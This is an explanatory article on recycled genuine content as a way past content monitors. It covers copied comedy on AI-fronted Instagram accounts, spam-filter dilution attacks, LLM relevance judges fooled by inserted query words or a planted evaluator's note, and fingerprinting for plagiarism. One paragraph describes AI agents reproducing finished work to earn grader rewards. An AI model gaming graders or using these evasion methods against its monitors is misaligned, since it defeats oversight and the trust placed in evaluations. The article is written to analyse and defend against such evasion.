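# Recycled legitimate content as a way to evade AI content monitors

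## What recycled content is and what a monitor can examine

Recycled content is genuine material, made by someone else or for another occasion, that a person or program submits as if it were new or their own. It causes trouble for content monitors, which are people or programs that accept or reject an item by reading only that item, as many spam filters, essay markers, code reviewers and automated graders do. These monitors look for material that is off-topic, badly made or harmful. Recycled content may be none of those things, because an honest person made it with care.

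### The copied jokes on Instagram

In October 2026, the magazine WIRED reported that Instagram accounts fronted by AI-generated women were performing comedians' material. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *Comedians Say Meta Allows AI Accounts Copying Jokes* (2026), a colleague told the American comic Julia Jasunas that an account named Aylen Skye, with 250,000 followers, had posted one of her jokes. The video copied the joke word for word, including the "ums" and "ahs", and advertised a website that redirected visitors to adult content on Fanvue, a subscription platform. WIRED identified eight comics whose videos such accounts had replicated.

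Torpey (2026) reported in *AI Comedians Are Stealing Jokes on Instagram to Sell OnlyFans Subscriptions* that another account, under the name Tiffany Sloane, had about 375,000 followers and 124 posts by 5 October. Its clips looked like ordinary short stand-up videos, and its biography did not disclose that the sets were AI-generated or came from real comedians. The victims were not all American. Loupia (2026), in *Des comptes Instagram font réciter à leurs avatars IA érotisés des blagues*, described avatars reciting sketches by Salima Passon, a comic from Marseille.

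Jasunas reported the Skye video for impersonation. She said that Meta, which owns Instagram, replied that the video broke no rule because Skye was passing the joke off as its own, not pretending to be her. Followers of a second comic, George Brett Olson, said they got the same answer when they reported a copy of his material. Even perfect detection would not have helped in these cases, because Instagram's guidelines prohibited impersonation but did not cover copying someone else's content, particularly content without copyright.

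Joke theft on Instagram is older than the AI avatars. The law professor Christopher Sprigman explained on Alabama Public Radio (2019) that comedians seldom sue because copyright protects the expression of a joke but not its idea, and because registering a joke and hiring a lawyer costs more than the joke is usually worth. Comedians instead bad-mouth a thief and refuse to share a bill with one. An Instagram account at the centre of a dispute that year lost some 300,000 followers within weeks. Damage to reputation works as a penalty for an offender with a reputation to lose, but the operator of an invented persona can presumably abandon it and start another.

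### Three forms

A *whole copy* repeats the entire original, as Skye's video did with Jasunas's words. A *genuine item with a small addition* keeps nearly all of the original and adds or changes a little. The addition or change is usually the payload, the part of a submission that serves the adversary, such as a scam link at the foot of a real newsletter or one harmful line in a working program. A *disguised copy* is content that someone has reworded or rearranged until little of the original wording remains, as when a student paraphrases a published essay sentence by sentence.

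One video can take more than one of these forms, depending on what the monitor compares. Skye's video was a whole copy of the script but a disguised copy of the footage, because the performer changed but the words didn't. Olson complained that the Sloane account had "screwed up my punchline", so some of the wording had changed in that case too.

The payload can also sit outside the item. Skye's video contained an advertisement for the website, but the Sloane account's link to OnlyFans, another subscription site, was in its highlights, which are saved stories pinned to an Instagram profile. A moderator who watched only the jokes would not have seen the link.

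Open reuse is not recycling in this sense. A comic who tells another's joke and names its author, or a programmer who includes a published library under its licence, is not presenting the material as new or as their own.

### How a content monitor arrives at a score

Most automated monitors turn an item into one or more numbers and compare them with a threshold. A relevance score measures how closely the item fits a topic, question or discussion. The simplest programs count the words the item shares with the topic and give rare words more weight. Newer ones use a neural network to convert each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then treats the item's and the topic's embeddings as vectors and computes the cosine of the angle between them, which is close to 1 for texts with nearly the same meaning and much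 lower for unrelated ones.

Quality scores usually come from a model trained on human-graded examples to predict the grade a person would give. Social platforms tend to predict interest instead. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram chief says stronger AI slop prevention is needed*, quoted Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, as saying that its ranking is meant "to connect you with content that you like", whether or not it is AI. Such a ranking system draws on viewers' reactions as well as on the item, so it is not purely a content monitor. But it has the same weakness, because a joke that has already worked with audiences is likely to do well, whoever appears to be telling it.

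An LLM judge is a large language model that scores an item against criteria in an operator's instruction, for example relevance, quality and novelty on a scale from 1 to 10. The model returns a number, often with reasons. Some operators show it two items and ask which is better. Unlike word counting, an LLM judge can evaluate the argument of an essay or the purpose of a piece of code. But unless the operator also supplies search results or a collection of earlier work, the model can judge novelty only from the item and what it learned in training. Its novelty score is then a guess, which may be right for a famous passage but wrong for a club comic's routine from last month.

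### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

The catch rate is the share of dishonest items that a monitor rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest items that it rejects. Judging how well a monitor performs requires both rates, since a monitor that rejects everything has a perfect catch rate.

Suppose 10,000 items arrive and 100 of them are recycled. A monitor with a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2% rejects 90 of the recycled items. It also rejects 198 of the 9,900 that are not recycled, so more than two-thirds of its rejections are mistakes. When recycled items are rare, a small false-alarm rate can do more damage than a mediocre catch rate.

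The two rates show why a monitor that reads only the item has trouble catching whole copies. Let *s*(*x*) be the score of an item *x*, and suppose the monitor accepts *x* when *s*(*x*) is at or above a threshold *t*. If *y* is an exact copy of *x*, then *s*(*y*) = *s*(*x*), so any threshold that accepts the original also accepts the copy. If someone copies honest items at random, the monitor rejects the copies at the same rate as the originals, so its catch rate equals its false-alarm rate. At the 2% false-alarm rate above, about 98 of 100 copies get in. Raising *t* catches more copies but rejects an equal share of honest items. If the copyist takes only well-regarded items, the catch rate falls below the false-alarm rate. An LLM judge may give the same text different scores on different runs, but that randomness affects originals and copies alike.

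This argument applies only to whole copies. Adding to or rewording the content changes *x* and may leave something for a careful reader to find. The argument also doesn't hold for a monitor that looks anything up, because it then uses more than the content.

### Four kinds of evidence

Someone who had to decide about the Skye video could examine four different things.

The **content** is the video itself, which contains a competent joke, an advertisement for a website and possibly some visual signs of AI generation. Nothing in it points to Jasunas. Signs of AI generation would not show that the joke was copied, since a comic could write new material and have an avatar perform it.

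**Attribution** means working out an item's source or author afterwards from the item itself. It would have been decisive here, because a transcript that matches Jasunas's recording down to the hesitations is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the monitor needs her recording in its collection, and it needs to compare the right features. In November 2026 Meta introduced Content Protection on Instagram, a tool that scans for what the company calls "visual matches" of a creator's original videos. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta expands content protection to Instagram*, wondered how the tool would handle AI versions that put the same performance in a new setting. Meta evidently saw this gap. Richardson (2026), in *At last! Instagram cracks down on the AI joke thieves*, reported that the company was separately testing script detection with a small number of creators, to find copies that keep the joke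 and change the visuals. To use Content Protection, creators must enrol and select their older videos by hand. According to The A.V. Club's *Meta finally gets around to introducing new tools* (2026), Meta had not announced at launch who was eligible.

**Provenance** is a record of an item's origin and changes, made as they happen and kept with the item. Often the maker signs it cryptographically, with a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that others can check. Such a record could have tied Jasunas's recording to her and to a date. Skye's video might have had a record naming the AI tool, or no record at all.

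Instagram's AI labels are similar to such a record but much weaker, and they show how narrow a statement of origin can be. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Dupré, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 Meta announced it would limit the reach of realistic AI-generated content without a label. MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* describes a new profile label for AI personas, without which the platform will not recommend their content. Viewers can learn from such a label that the woman on the stage does not exist, but not who wrote the joke. An account could carry both labels and keep reciting Jasunas's material, and most of Skye's posts already had an AI flag when WIRED wrote about them.

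**Behavioural context** covers what a monitor's operator knows about the submitter's actions beyond the item itself, such as timing, history, links and coordination with other accounts. In this case, many of the copying accounts followed each other, according to Bot Mutiny. The earliest post on the Sloane account dated from 11 September, so the account averaged about five posts a day if that was really its first. Torpey reported that Olivia Carter, whose routine about a personal trainer had been on Netflix, could not at first see the copies of it because the account had blocked her. In an earlier case, 404 Media's *People Are Using AI to Create Influencers With Down Syndrome* linked a network of accounts through the biographies and videos they reused and, for some, the sales pages they shared.

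But most of these signs can have innocent explanations. Comics follow other comics, some new accounts grow fast, and many real people sell subscriptions. Behaviour can suggest that accounts belong to one scheme, but it doesn't show whose jokes they are telling. The number of accounts is also a problem. In Marketplace's *"AI pimping" accounts are exploding on social media* (2024), the 404 Media journalist Jason Koebler said that by December 2024 there were too many accounts pasting AI-generated faces onto real women's bodies for anyone to track.

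### Genuine, good, fresh, and from the right person

Much confusion about recycled content comes from conflating four properties that an item can have independently. A doctor's sick note illustrates all four.

- *Genuine*: the doctor really wrote it. A genuine note can be illegible.
- *Good*: it is clear, complete and to the point. So is a skilful forgery.
- *Fresh*: the doctor wrote it for the present illness. Last winter's note, handed in again in spring, is genuine and has no freshness.
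- *Submitted by the person entitled to submit it*: a note that the doctor wrote this morning for one employee is worthless in the hands of a colleague with the same surname.

In computer security, reusing something like last winter's note is called a replay. Someone sends a genuine, validly signed item again in a setting it was not made for. If a bank received the same signed payment order twice and checked only the signature, it would pay twice, because the signature would still be valid.

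Relevance and quality scores measure whether an item is good, and a signature helps establish that it is genuine. To judge whether the item is fresh, a monitor needs a date or something else that ties it to the occasion. To judge whether the submitter is entitled to use it, the monitor needs to know who the submitter is. Jasunas's joke was good and was genuinely a comedian's work, but when Skye told it, it was neither fresh nor Skye's to tell. A quality score could not detect either problem.

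### Who recycles content, and why

Spammers recycle good material only to get attention or trust for a link or an offer. The Instagram accounts fit this description, although not everyone regarded them as spam. Justine Moore, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, called the Sloane account "a genius OnlyFans marketing hack". Students recycle essays to avoid the work of writing them. The copied essay carries no link or offer, and the harm is the false claim about who did the work.

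Someone attacking software may care about only one line of code and can hide it among genuine changes. A reviewer who finds page after page of sound, useful changes has less reason to suspect that line.

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as search and a code editor. They may recycle content without anyone having planned it. If training or an automated grader rewards work that looks finished, an agent can easily earn the reward by reproducing finished work. The operator may not know this is happening, and the agent need not intend to deceive.

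### Where the four views divide

People who run or study monitors disagree about which of the four kinds of evidence to rely on most. Their disagreement depends on three questions.

*Does the harm have to appear in the text under review?* If a monitor's job is to stop harmful text, it should let a harmless joke pass, and the link in the Sloane account's highlights is outside its responsibility. YouTube comment bots that repeat other viewers' remarks raise the same question.

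When a small harmful change is hidden inside genuine code, the harm is in the submission, so a reviewer could in principle find it by reading closely. Whether the reviewer finds it in practice depends on how much sound code surrounds the change and how ordinary the change looks.

Copying can be hard to tell apart from honest reuse. Comedians have used many setups and punchlines for years in slightly different forms, so a script detector strict enough to catch every stolen joke may also flag comedians who stole nothing. Plagiarism by AI research agents is also hard to identify, because their output may restate an earlier idea in entirely new words.

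## The case for judging the content itself

Paul Graham, a programmer building a web-based mail reader, argued in *A Plan for Spam* (2002) that content is the one thing a spammer cannot do without. He observed that spammers had so far circumvented every other barrier, but "they have to deliver their message, whatever it is". If software can recognise the message, a new address or mail server won't help the sender.

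The same reasoning applies to the Aylen Skye account. Its operator could change the avatar's face, the account's name and the joke, but each video still had to tell viewers about the website. The reasoning works less well for the Tiffany Sloane account, because its link was outside the videos.

Graham also gave an economic reason why a filter need not be perfect. He put the response rate to spam at 15 per million messages at best, against 3,000 per million for a mailed catalogue. Spammers could live on so few replies only because sending cost them almost nothing. A filter that forces them to tone down the sales pitch hurts them even when a message gets through, because fewer readers respond to a bland one. Graham expected many spammers to give up under enough of this pressure.

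### How Graham's filter works

Graham first spent about six months writing rules for individual features of spam. A rule that looked only for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection, with a false-alarm rate of 1.2%. The last few per cent were much harder to catch, and stricter rules rejected more innocent mail, so he turned to statistics.

The filter starts from two collections, one of spam and one of legitimate mail, each with about 4,000 messages. It splits every message into words, including the headers and the hidden formatting code, and counts how often each word occurs in each collection. From these counts it calculates a spam probability *p* for each word:

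*p* = *b* / (*b* + *g*)

Here *b* is the word's count in the spam collection divided by the number of spam messages, and *g* is twice its count in the legitimate collection divided by the number of legitimate messages. Graham capped both at 1. He doubled the legitimate count to avoid losing real messages, which he thought far worse than receiving spam. If a word occurs 200 times in 4,000 spam messages and 10 times in 4,000 legitimate ones, *b* is 0.05, *g* is 0.005 and *p* is about 0.91. A word that occurs only in spam gets a *p* of 0.99, and a word that occurs only in legitimate mail gets 0.01. The filter ignores words that are too rare to judge.

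When a new message arrives, the filter picks out the fifteen words whose probabilities are farthest from 0.5, in either direction. A word that it has never seen counts as 0.4, slightly innocent. It then combines the fifteen values:

P = ∏*p* / (∏*p* + ∏(1 − *p*))

The symbol ∏ means the product of the fifteen values. The formula treats each word as a separate piece of evidence and assumes that a message is equally likely to be spam or legitimate before anyone reads it. If P is above 0.9, the filter treats the message as spam. One spam in Graham's appendix contained "madam" and "promotion", both at 0.99, but also "shortest" at 0.05 and "sorry" at 0.08. It scored 0.9027, just high enough for the filter to catch it.

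Graham reported fewer than 5 misses per 1,000 spams and no false alarms. A year later, *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003) reported a catch rate of over 99.7%. For both results, he trained and tested the filter on his own mail, which he considered fair because he wanted every user to have a personal filter. The statistics also revealed signs of spam that he would not have thought of, such as "ff0000", the code for bright red text, which was as good an indicator as any pornographic term.

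These figures are weaker evidence for reading content than they seem, because some of the filter's success came from message headers, which include the sender's address and the servers that a message passed through. In 2003 Graham himself judged that headers alone would be enough to catch most spam of the time.

### Why innocent words dilute a score

Suppose a message has only two telling words, each with a probability of 0.99. The product of the probabilities is 0.9801 and the product of their complements is 0.0001, so P = 0.9801 / 0.9802, or about 0.9999. Now the sender adds two words at 0.01. Both products become 0.9801 × 0.0001, so P is 0.5 and the message gets through. A third word at 0.01 would lower P to 0.01.

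The incriminating words are still there, but in this formula a word with a spam probability of 0.99 multiplies the odds of spam by 99 and a word at 0.01 divides them by 99, so the two cancel out. Because the filter uses only fifteen words, strongly innocent words can also displace weaker evidence of spam.

The filter makes the problem worse by treating words as independent evidence, when related words often appear together. Someone who mentions one programming language often mentions another, but the filter counts each name as a separate reason to trust the message. Graham described a spam from a web-hosting business that got past his filter by chance. It contained the programming language names "perl", "python" and "tcl", and also "Morris", the name of a friend. These outweighed "guarantee" and "prices", which had spam probabilities of 0.98 and 0.94.

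Graham did not think that spammers could do this on purpose. He noted that the words that saved the hosting advertisement would have been neutral for most people. In a December 2002 reply, quoted in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006), he argued that the most innocent words are the names of a user's friends and the terms of their work. These differ for each recipient, and a spammer has no way of knowing them.

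By August 2003 spammers were testing this reply by attaching long passages from books and news-agency articles to their advertisements. Graham saw almost no effect. The passages didn't look like spam, but they didn't look much like his mail either, so most of their words barely affected the filter's result. A personal filter compares a message with what one person usually receives, so good writing alone was not enough to get through.

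### Senders who guess and senders who can query

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many words must be added to a spam message to get it past a filter. They used mail that volunteers on Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, had labelled as spam or legitimate. They trained on 500,000 messages from before May 2004 and tested on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first eight days of May.

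Lowd and Meek built two filters. The naive Bayes filter combines separate word probabilities, much as Graham's does. The maximum entropy filter sets all the word weights together to best separate spam from legitimate mail. They fixed the false-alarm rate of both at 10%, which is high, and explained that some of the apparent false alarms were labelling mistakes by users. For each filter, they estimated how many extra words would get half of the blocked spam through.

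Some senders guess which words to add to their spam without ever seeing the filter's decisions. Adding random dictionary words made their messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers had already tried it. Adding the most common English words helped, but it took more than 800 of them. Words that are common in ordinary text and rare in spam worked much better.

Senders who could query the filter needed far fewer words to get past it, but they had to submit thousands of test messages to see which ones it blocked.

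| What the sender can do | Naive Bayes filter | Maximum entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| Guess from public texts | 112 words | 149 words |
| Query until enough helpful words turn up | 59 words (3,083 queries) | 20 words (4,262 queries) |
| Query for the most helpful words | 29 words (61,982 queries) | 9 words (68,987 queries) |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, but it was weaker against senders who could query it, because it gave some words very large weights. An operator who compares monitors only on ordinary material could easily choose the more fragile one.

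The experiment does not refute Graham, though, because his defence depended on personal filters, which would force a sender to find a new list of words for each recipient. Lowd and Meek had too few labelled messages per user to train personal filters, so they trained a single filter for everyone. Their results count against large shared filters, which are also the easiest for a provider to run.

Operators can make querying harder by withholding feedback. In a 2004 experiment by Graham-Cumming, adding random words without feedback got only 0.04% of the modified spams delivered. He then used a remote image that reported when a message had arrived, and with this feedback he found a small set of words that worked, but he had to send 10,000 messages to a single user. Operators can block such images and stop returning delivery errors.

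The only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective was frequent retraining. Before retraining, adding words found by querying the filter cut the amount of blocked spam by 63% to almost 100%, depending on the filter and the word list. After retraining on spam that contained such words, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the words were added. But the retraining spam and the test spam used the same word lists. In practice, the operator has to retrain faster than senders find new words. Lowd and Meek were less hopeful about detecting strings of unrelated words, because a sender could find genuine paragraphs containing the same words.

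### Scoring the parts separately

Dilution works because the filter adds up evidence from the whole message. *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) describes a filter that divides a message into segments, scores each one and rejects the message if any segment is spam. Graham had proposed a similar idea in 2003, which was to rescore only the part of a message that contained the suspicious words.

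If *p*ⱼ is the probability that segment *j* is spam, the probability for the whole message is:

P = 1 − ∏(1 − *p*ⱼ)

If a message has one segment at 0.99 and another at 0.01, Graham's formula gives 0.5, but this one gives 1 − 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.99. Adding an innocent segment can never lower P, and can raise it only slightly.

Jorgensen and colleagues tested the idea on 36,674 emails from a public collection. They sorted the emails by date into eleven sets, trained on each set and tested on the next. In the test sets, they padded half of the spam with up to 500 words typical of legitimate mail. They measured the share of spam caught while holding precision at 0.9, meaning nine out of ten rejected messages were spam.

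The catch rate of ordinary logistic regression, which scores the message as a whole, fell from 0.986 with no added words to 0.567 with 500. When each message was cut in half and the halves were scored separately, the rate fell somewhat less, from 0.972 to 0.673. The best method ignored word order and sorted the words into spam-like, neutral and innocent groups. The added words went into the innocent group and did not affect the spam-like group, so the catch rate fell only from 0.963 to 0.927.

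In exchange for this protection, the three-group filter caught slightly less ordinary spam than logistic regression did. It also couldn't ignore innocent words entirely. When the researchers kept only the spam-like group, added words had no effect, but the catch rate never rose above 0.757. When they assumed a sender who knew the training data and the exact words the filter used, they considered every filter defeated for practical purposes, although the three-group version still held up best.

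Long items are also more prone to false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags 2% of honest segments and its mistakes are independent, an honest item with twenty segments has about a one-in-three chance of rejection (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). To keep false alarms down, the operator has to require stronger evidence before flagging a segment, which may let a mild payload pass.

Segment scoring suits a genuine item with a small addition. It does nothing about a whole copy, which has no bad segment to find.

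### LLM judges and the words of the question

A defender of content monitoring could answer that dilution works against monitors that count words, but would not work against one that understands the text. Research on search engines offers a test of this claim. To evaluate a search engine, researchers need to know which documents are relevant to which queries. They used to pay people to decide, but many now use an LLM judge. Some collections already have human labels, so researchers can compare the LLM's judgments with those of people.

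Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues gave an early warning in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, presented in December 2024. They asked nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to judge passages that human assessors had graded from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Several models agreed with the assessors about as well as people agree with each other, but most labelled too many passages relevant. The assessors had judged 33% of the passages relevant, while GPT-4 with the simplest instruction accepted 53% and Claude 3 Opus 61%. A model's "relevant" label was much less reliable than its "irrelevant" label, which was usually right.

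The passages that the models wrongly accepted tended to contain words from the query. To test whether these words caused the errors, Alaofi and colleagues inserted query words into passages that could not be relevant. Some were real passages that both the assessors and the model had rejected, and others were strings of 100 random words. With the simplest instruction, GPT-4 rated about 26% of the random strings containing the query as perfectly relevant. More detailed instructions made this rarer, and GPT-4o, a newer model at the time, was largely resistant to the inserted words, especially in the random strings.

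All those models are now old, but *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li et al., February 2026) repeated part of the work with four small open models, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B. The models rated 19% to 45% of passages too high when choosing between relevant and irrelevant, and 45% to 67% too high on the four-point scale. They rated far fewer too low. An operator couldn't use the models' confidence to find the mistakes, because they were almost as confident when wrong as when right.

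Yu and colleagues then inserted one sentence at the start of passages that both people and the models had called irrelevant. The sentence either answered the query without using its words, used its words without saying anything useful, or just repeated the query. Passages with a sentence that answered the query usually scored only a 1 or a 2. When the sentence was just the query, Gemma rated most of the passages as perfectly relevant, while Mistral and Qwen were fairly robust, so the weakness varies a good deal even among small models.

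### How far stronger judges reduce the error

Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, compared how well models judge whether Wikipedia articles are relevant to a query. Their hardest irrelevant articles were ones that search engines had ranked highly. On one set of queries, Llama-3.1-8B correctly rejected only 30% of these, against 78% for GPT-4.1-mini and 81% for GPT-4o-mini. But the stronger GPT models also accepted fewer of the articles that people had found relevant. GPT-4.1-mini accepted 61% of those and GPT-4o-mini 57%, against 90% for Llama.

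If the judge were a monitor, its catch rate would have risen from 30% to about 80%, and its false-alarm rate from 10% to about 40%. Much of the improvement therefore came from flagging more articles of both kinds. Averaged over the two kinds, accuracy rose from 60% to 69%, a real but much smaller gain. The researchers also found only a weak link between Llama's false acceptances and the presence of query words, contrary to the 2024 result.

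More recent models do better, and their results cast doubt on using human grades as the standard. In *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval*, Benescu and de Jong (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to grade passages on the four-point scale. Its average grade was 1.23 when it reasoned before answering and 1.03 when it did not, compared with 0.79 for the human assessors. Reasoning therefore made the model worse by the usual measure, which is agreement with human grades.

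Benescu and de Jong then read the 94 passages that people had graded 0 and the reasoning model had graded 3, and judged the model wrong on only five. For example, one query asked for the difference between two McDonald's burgers, and the assessors had given a 0 to a passage saying that one has one slice of cheese instead of two. Benescu and de Jong knew both grades when judging, and they checked only the most extreme disagreements. Still, some of what Yu and colleagues counted as overrating may also be human error, because Benescu and de Jong used one of that study's two collections. That doubt doesn't extend to the sentences Yu and colleagues inserted, since adding a bare query to an irrelevant passage cannot make the passage answer the query.

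Recent models do well at a different task, judging whether a source supports a claim. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared its LLM judges with human annotators. One annotator marked 46 of 101 claims as unsupported. Gemini 3 Flash missed none of them and GPT-5.2 missed one, with few false alarms. Agreement with another annotator, on different claims, was lower, at 90% for Gemini and 82% for GPT-5.2. Many of GPT-5.2's disagreements were over borderline claims that it judged overstated but the annotator accepted.

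Larger models are not always harder to mislead. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested the effect of showing a judge a planted false evaluator's note. Among decision models, which are built to return a choice instead of written text, the note reversed up to 4.7% of verdicts from the five most robust, but 49% of those from Mercury-Decide. Within one family of small models, the larger versions were more vulnerable when they had to pick the better of two answers. They were less vulnerable when they worked through a checklist, with the share of verdicts reversed falling from 42% for the smallest model to 16% for the largest. Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* that planted query phrases still misled two mid-sized models.

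Operators can reduce the error without changing models. Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) noted in *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* that LLM judges often see only a short query and have to guess what the searcher wanted. Human assessors traditionally also get a description of the need and of what counts as relevant. When the researchers had a model write these out first, the judges accepted fewer documents and agreed better with people. A platform could similarly give its monitor a full account of what a submission is for, instead of a topic or title.

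These improvements help against material that only *looks* relevant, but even a perfect judge of relevance and quality would accept Skye's copy of Jasunas's joke.

### What content monitoring does not need

A content monitor can judge an item that has no recorded history. It doesn't need a signature, a date, a record of how the item was made or a copy of the original. That matters for old material and for anything made with tools that keep no records.

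A monitor that judges the content itself also doesn't need to know who sent it. Graham once hoped to filter mail from unknown addresses more strictly than mail from known ones, but he gave up the idea because people have more than one address and an old friend may write from a new one. A monitor that reads only the item treats a newcomer's work like anyone else's and lets people submit things anonymously.

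The operator also doesn't have to watch what people do elsewhere. Graham's filter could learn from mail a user had already received, which the user sorted with two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam. Its decisions were easy to check because it could list the fifteen words behind each one and the weight it gave them. A sender can dispute such a list without explaining who their contacts are or why their account is new.

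Graham expected filters to be the most effective single measure against spam, but he also welcomed laws and other technical defences, because anything that constrains spammers makes their messages easier to recognise.

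## The case for tracing text to its source or author

Copied text always has a source, even when nothing in the text itself is wrong, as with Aylen Skye's joke in Julia Jasunas's routine. People who favour attribution therefore argue that a monitor can identify a copy by finding its source, without having to find a fault in the text.

An attribution monitor has a collection *C* of earlier items. When it receives an item *y*, it looks for the closest one in the collection:

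*m*(*y*) = the highest value of sim(*y*, *z*) for any *z* in *C*

Here sim is a similarity measure. The monitor flags *y* when *m*(*y*) is above a threshold. If *y* is an exact copy of something in *C*, *m*(*y*) reaches its maximum, while an honestly produced new item usually gets a much lower value. Whole copies are therefore the easiest case for attribution, although a content monitor cannot tell them from their originals.

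### Retrieval and comparison

Comparing a submission closely with every item in a large collection would take too long, so plagiarism detectors usually work in two steps. PAN, a series of workshops on text forensics that began in 2007, runs public tests of both. Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) define the steps in *Overview of PAN 2026*. In *source retrieval*, a program receives a suspicious document and a collection, and must list all the document's sources or report that there are none. In *text alignment*, it must match each plagiarised paragraph with the source paragraphs it came from. The plagiarised text may merge several source paragraphs into one or spread one over several.

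If the retrieval step misses the source, the text is never closely compared with it, and the copy goes undetected. If the comparison step is too lenient about what counts as a match, an honest author may be accused of copying because someone else wrote about the same subject.

Alignment also produces evidence that people can check, because it puts two passages side by side. If a genuine item has a small addition, the program marks everything that matches the original, leaving only the addition unmarked. Comparing code with its original works the same way.

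### Winnowing

Fingerprinting is the classic method for detecting copies that keep the original wording. *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) describes a way to reduce a document to a small set of numbers that can still be used to detect partial copies.

The program first removes spaces, punctuation and capitals, which leaves "adorunrunrunadorunrun". It then lists every run of *k* consecutive characters, called a *k*-gram. With *k* = 5 the list begins "adoru", "dorun", "orunr", "runru" and has 17 entries. A hash function turns each *k*-gram into a number, always giving the same number for the same characters. Suppose the hashes are:

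77 74 42 17 95 53 17 95 8 88 67 39 77 74 42 17 95

Storing every hash would take more space than the documents themselves, so the program keeps only some of the hashes. It slides a window of *w* hashes along the list and keeps the smallest hash in each window, or the rightmost one if there is a tie. With *w* = 4, the first window is (77, 74, 42, 17) and the program keeps 17. The same 17 is the smallest hash in the next two windows, so they add nothing. The fourth, (17, 95, 53, 17), has a tie, and the program keeps the second 17. By the end of the line, it has kept five of the 17 hashes: 17, 17, 8, 39 and 17. The program stores these, with their positions, as the document's fingerprints.

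Choosing the minimum guarantees that two documents share at least one fingerprint if they share a run of at least *w* + *k* − 1 characters, which is eight in the example. A run that long contains *w* overlapping *k*-grams, enough to fill a window. Since the choice depends only on what is in the window, the program picks the same hash in both documents. In the example line, "adorunrun" occurs at the start and at the end, and both times the window (77, 74, 42, 17) gives the fingerprint 17. The method finds no match shorter than *k* characters, except in the rare case where two different *k*-grams have the same hash. An operator can therefore set *k* high enough to ignore common phrases.

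On random data, the program keeps about 2/(*w* + 1) of the hashes. Schleimer and colleagues tested this on 500,000 web pages with *k* = 50 and *w* = 100, settings that guarantee a match for any shared run of 149 characters. The program kept 38.5 million of 1.94 billion hashes, or about 2%. An older method, which keeps every hash divisible by 50, needed about as much space but did not guarantee a match. On the same pages, it left a stretch of more than 29,900 characters with no fingerprints.

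Padding a copied passage with new text could dilute a spam score, but it doesn't hide the copy from fingerprinting, because the fingerprints inside the passage stay the same. Reordering paragraphs also has little effect, because the program doesn't use a passage's position to choose its fingerprints.

Aiken had run MOSS, a service that compares students' programming assignments, since 1997. Before fingerprinting, such a service can replace all variable names with one symbol, so that renaming variables doesn't hide a match. It can also fingerprint the code that an instructor handed out and discard any match with it, so that students are not accused of copying what they were told to use. The researchers reported that no user had ever complained of a false match and that they had traced every missed match to a programming bug or a user's misunderstanding. This is experience from running a service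 rather than a measured error rate. A false match here means only that the text was not really shared, so even a correct match does not prove copying, because two students can share text for innocent reasons.

Scale is a more recent problem. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes winnowing as still highly effective but impractical for searching the billions of items used to train code-writing models.

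### Why rewording defeats exact matching

Changing one character changes every *k*-gram that contains it. With *k* = 50, a single new word can alter more than fifty *k*-grams. A paraphrase changes words in nearly every sentence, so few long runs of unchanged text survive, and the guarantee doesn't cover shorter ones.

In *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*, Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) tested how well programs detect plagiarism paraphrased by language models. They took pairs of scientific papers on similar subjects, had language models paraphrase paragraphs from one, and replaced paragraphs in the other with the results. A program from the 2012 workshop, which looks for overlapping word or character sequences, found 5% of the plagiarised text on average, while the best program based on embeddings found 83%.

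That gain came with many false alarms. The embedding program's precision was 0.45, so more than half of what it flagged was not plagiarised. Some papers in the test contained legitimate paragraphs that a language model had reworded without using the other paper in the pair. A program based on Llama embeddings flagged these about twice as often as real plagiarism. The organisers suspected that the paired papers were so close in subject that this program couldn't distinguish shared meaning from copying.

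The new methods were also fragile. One of the 2025 entries found 56% of the plagiarised text in the new data but only 4% in the workshop's 2012 data. The old program still had a precision of 0.93 on the 2012 data, although it found only 24% of the plagiarised text.

Exact overlap can help detect paraphrase when the task is easier. In *Beyond Representational Similarity*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) used papers from the 2025 test but asked only whether one paper in a pair had reused the other, without locating the passages. Overlap of short character sequences caught 96% of the plagiarised pairs, but it also flagged 39% of the pairs without plagiarism, too many to act on without a closer look.

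### Ranking by words and by meaning

Source retrieval needs a quick way to rank a large collection of documents by how likely each is to be the source. The standard word-based method is BM25, which scores each document by the words it shares with the text being traced and gives rare words more weight. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score, and long documents get no advantage simply for containing more words. BM25 ignores word order, so it can still find the source of a paraphrase that keeps the technical terms.

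Embeddings can find a source even when the paraphrase replaces those terms. But two independent papers on one subject also have similar embeddings, and a single embedding of a long paper blends everything in it. Many systems therefore run both methods and merge the rankings.

### The PAN 2026 test

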